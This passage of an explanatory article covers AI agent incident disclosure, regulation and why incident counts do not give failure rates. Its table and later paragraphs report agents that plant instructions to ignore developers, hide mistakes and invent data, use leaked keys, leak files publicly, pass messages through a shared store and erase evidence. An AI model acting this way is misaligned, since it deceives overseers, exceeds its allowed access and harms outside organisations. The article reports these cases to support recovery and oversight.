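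The notice also went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. If the shop's agent damages somebody else's system, the developer should phone the people who run it, give the time, the address and the method, and follow up in writing when she knows more.

### Who hears about an incident

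Telling the public about an incident is a separate duty from telling the owner of the damaged system. OpenAI set out a procedure for public disclosure in September. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. If colleagues decide against disclosure, an employee can appeal to senior leadership.

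Complex cases that involve outsiders generally go on the slowest track, so the Medicare case would probably have had no fixed deadline. There can be good reasons to wait. The Australian agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. But the scheme is voluntary, as Forlini notes, and OpenAI can still keep cases to itself. OpenAI adopted the scheme after outsiders reported one of its incidents before the company did.

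The first six reports are also a useful checklist for recovery, because each suggests something that halting one agent would leave behind:

| What OpenAI reported | What the clean-up would have to include |
|---|---|
| An unreleased Astra model wrote instructions to ignore developers into 27 summaries of its own context | Deleting the summaries before any run resumes from them |
| Models in GPT-5.6 Sol's training set out to hide mistakes and invent missing data | Checking the results against the original data |
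| A model used exposed keys it found on GitHub, then made up earnings figures | Telling the keys' owners, who can revoke them |
| Models uploaded task files to public websites to get citations or image-search results | Asking the websites to delete the files, and assuming that someone has copied them |
| Agents in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board | Removing the messages, which other agents might still follow |
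| Agents with instructions to use only local files shared a workbook through public websites | Finding every copy, and checking who downloaded it |

OpenAI has added cases since, including the agent that wrote email-copying scripts after a context reset, which it disclosed a month after the event.

Outside organisations see a wider range of incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 report drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR (2026) rates each incident on two scales, how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and what it did to avoid detection. The second scale matters for recovery because an agent that erases evidence may have damaged the log, which would otherwise be a usable record of what it did.

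Four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, will work with OpenAI's internal systems. Apollo Research will see records of flagged behaviour and interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those records could show how often OpenAI's monitors stop runs that should have continued.

California is trying to obtain information through the courts. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. The state says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it has disclosed publicly. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of not answering detailed questions about these cases. OpenAI replies that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI"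 over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

Australia plans to make reporting compulsory. A government review concluded that the Medicare break-in had violated no current law, and in November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is that companies must report AI-caused breaches within a fixed period, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The length of that period is still unclear. National standards due by the end of 2026 are to specify how companies must notify the government, and legislation is planned for 2027. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which should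 make them less likely to delay a report until they have a complete account.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

None of these counts shows how often agents fail. The number of incidents that a company finds is:

incidents found = number of runs × failure rate × share of failures detected

Readers can't tell from incident counts alone which company's agents fail more often. They also need the number of runs. If one company reports ten incidents in a million runs, another reports two in ten thousand, and both detect every incident, the second company's agents fail 20 times as often despite its lower count.

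California's figure of 80 cases doesn't include the number of runs. The closest available figure is OpenAI's reference to billions of runs in the review that uncovered the Medicare case, but nobody has said that all 80 cases came from that review. If they came from one billion runs, the rate would be one in 12.5 million. Many of those runs may have had no tools or no route to an outside system. If only a million had both tools and a route, the rate among them would be one in 12,500. The second rate would be the relevant one for someone about to give an agent internet access.

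Incident counts also depend on how companies group events. OpenAI's first report describes 27 altered summaries as one incident, while another company might list them as 27. Better monitoring raises the count too, even if the agents behave no worse, so a law that punished high counts would give companies a reason to monitor less. Regulators would learn more if they asked for the number of runs, the tools and access those runs had, and the share of runs that a person or program had checked.

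The shop can keep such figures with little extra work, because its harness already logs every run. The developer only has to record uneventful runs as well as failures, separately for each kind of task. After 300 runs without an incident, she could be 95% confident that the incident rate was below 1%, provided she would have noticed an incident if one had happened.
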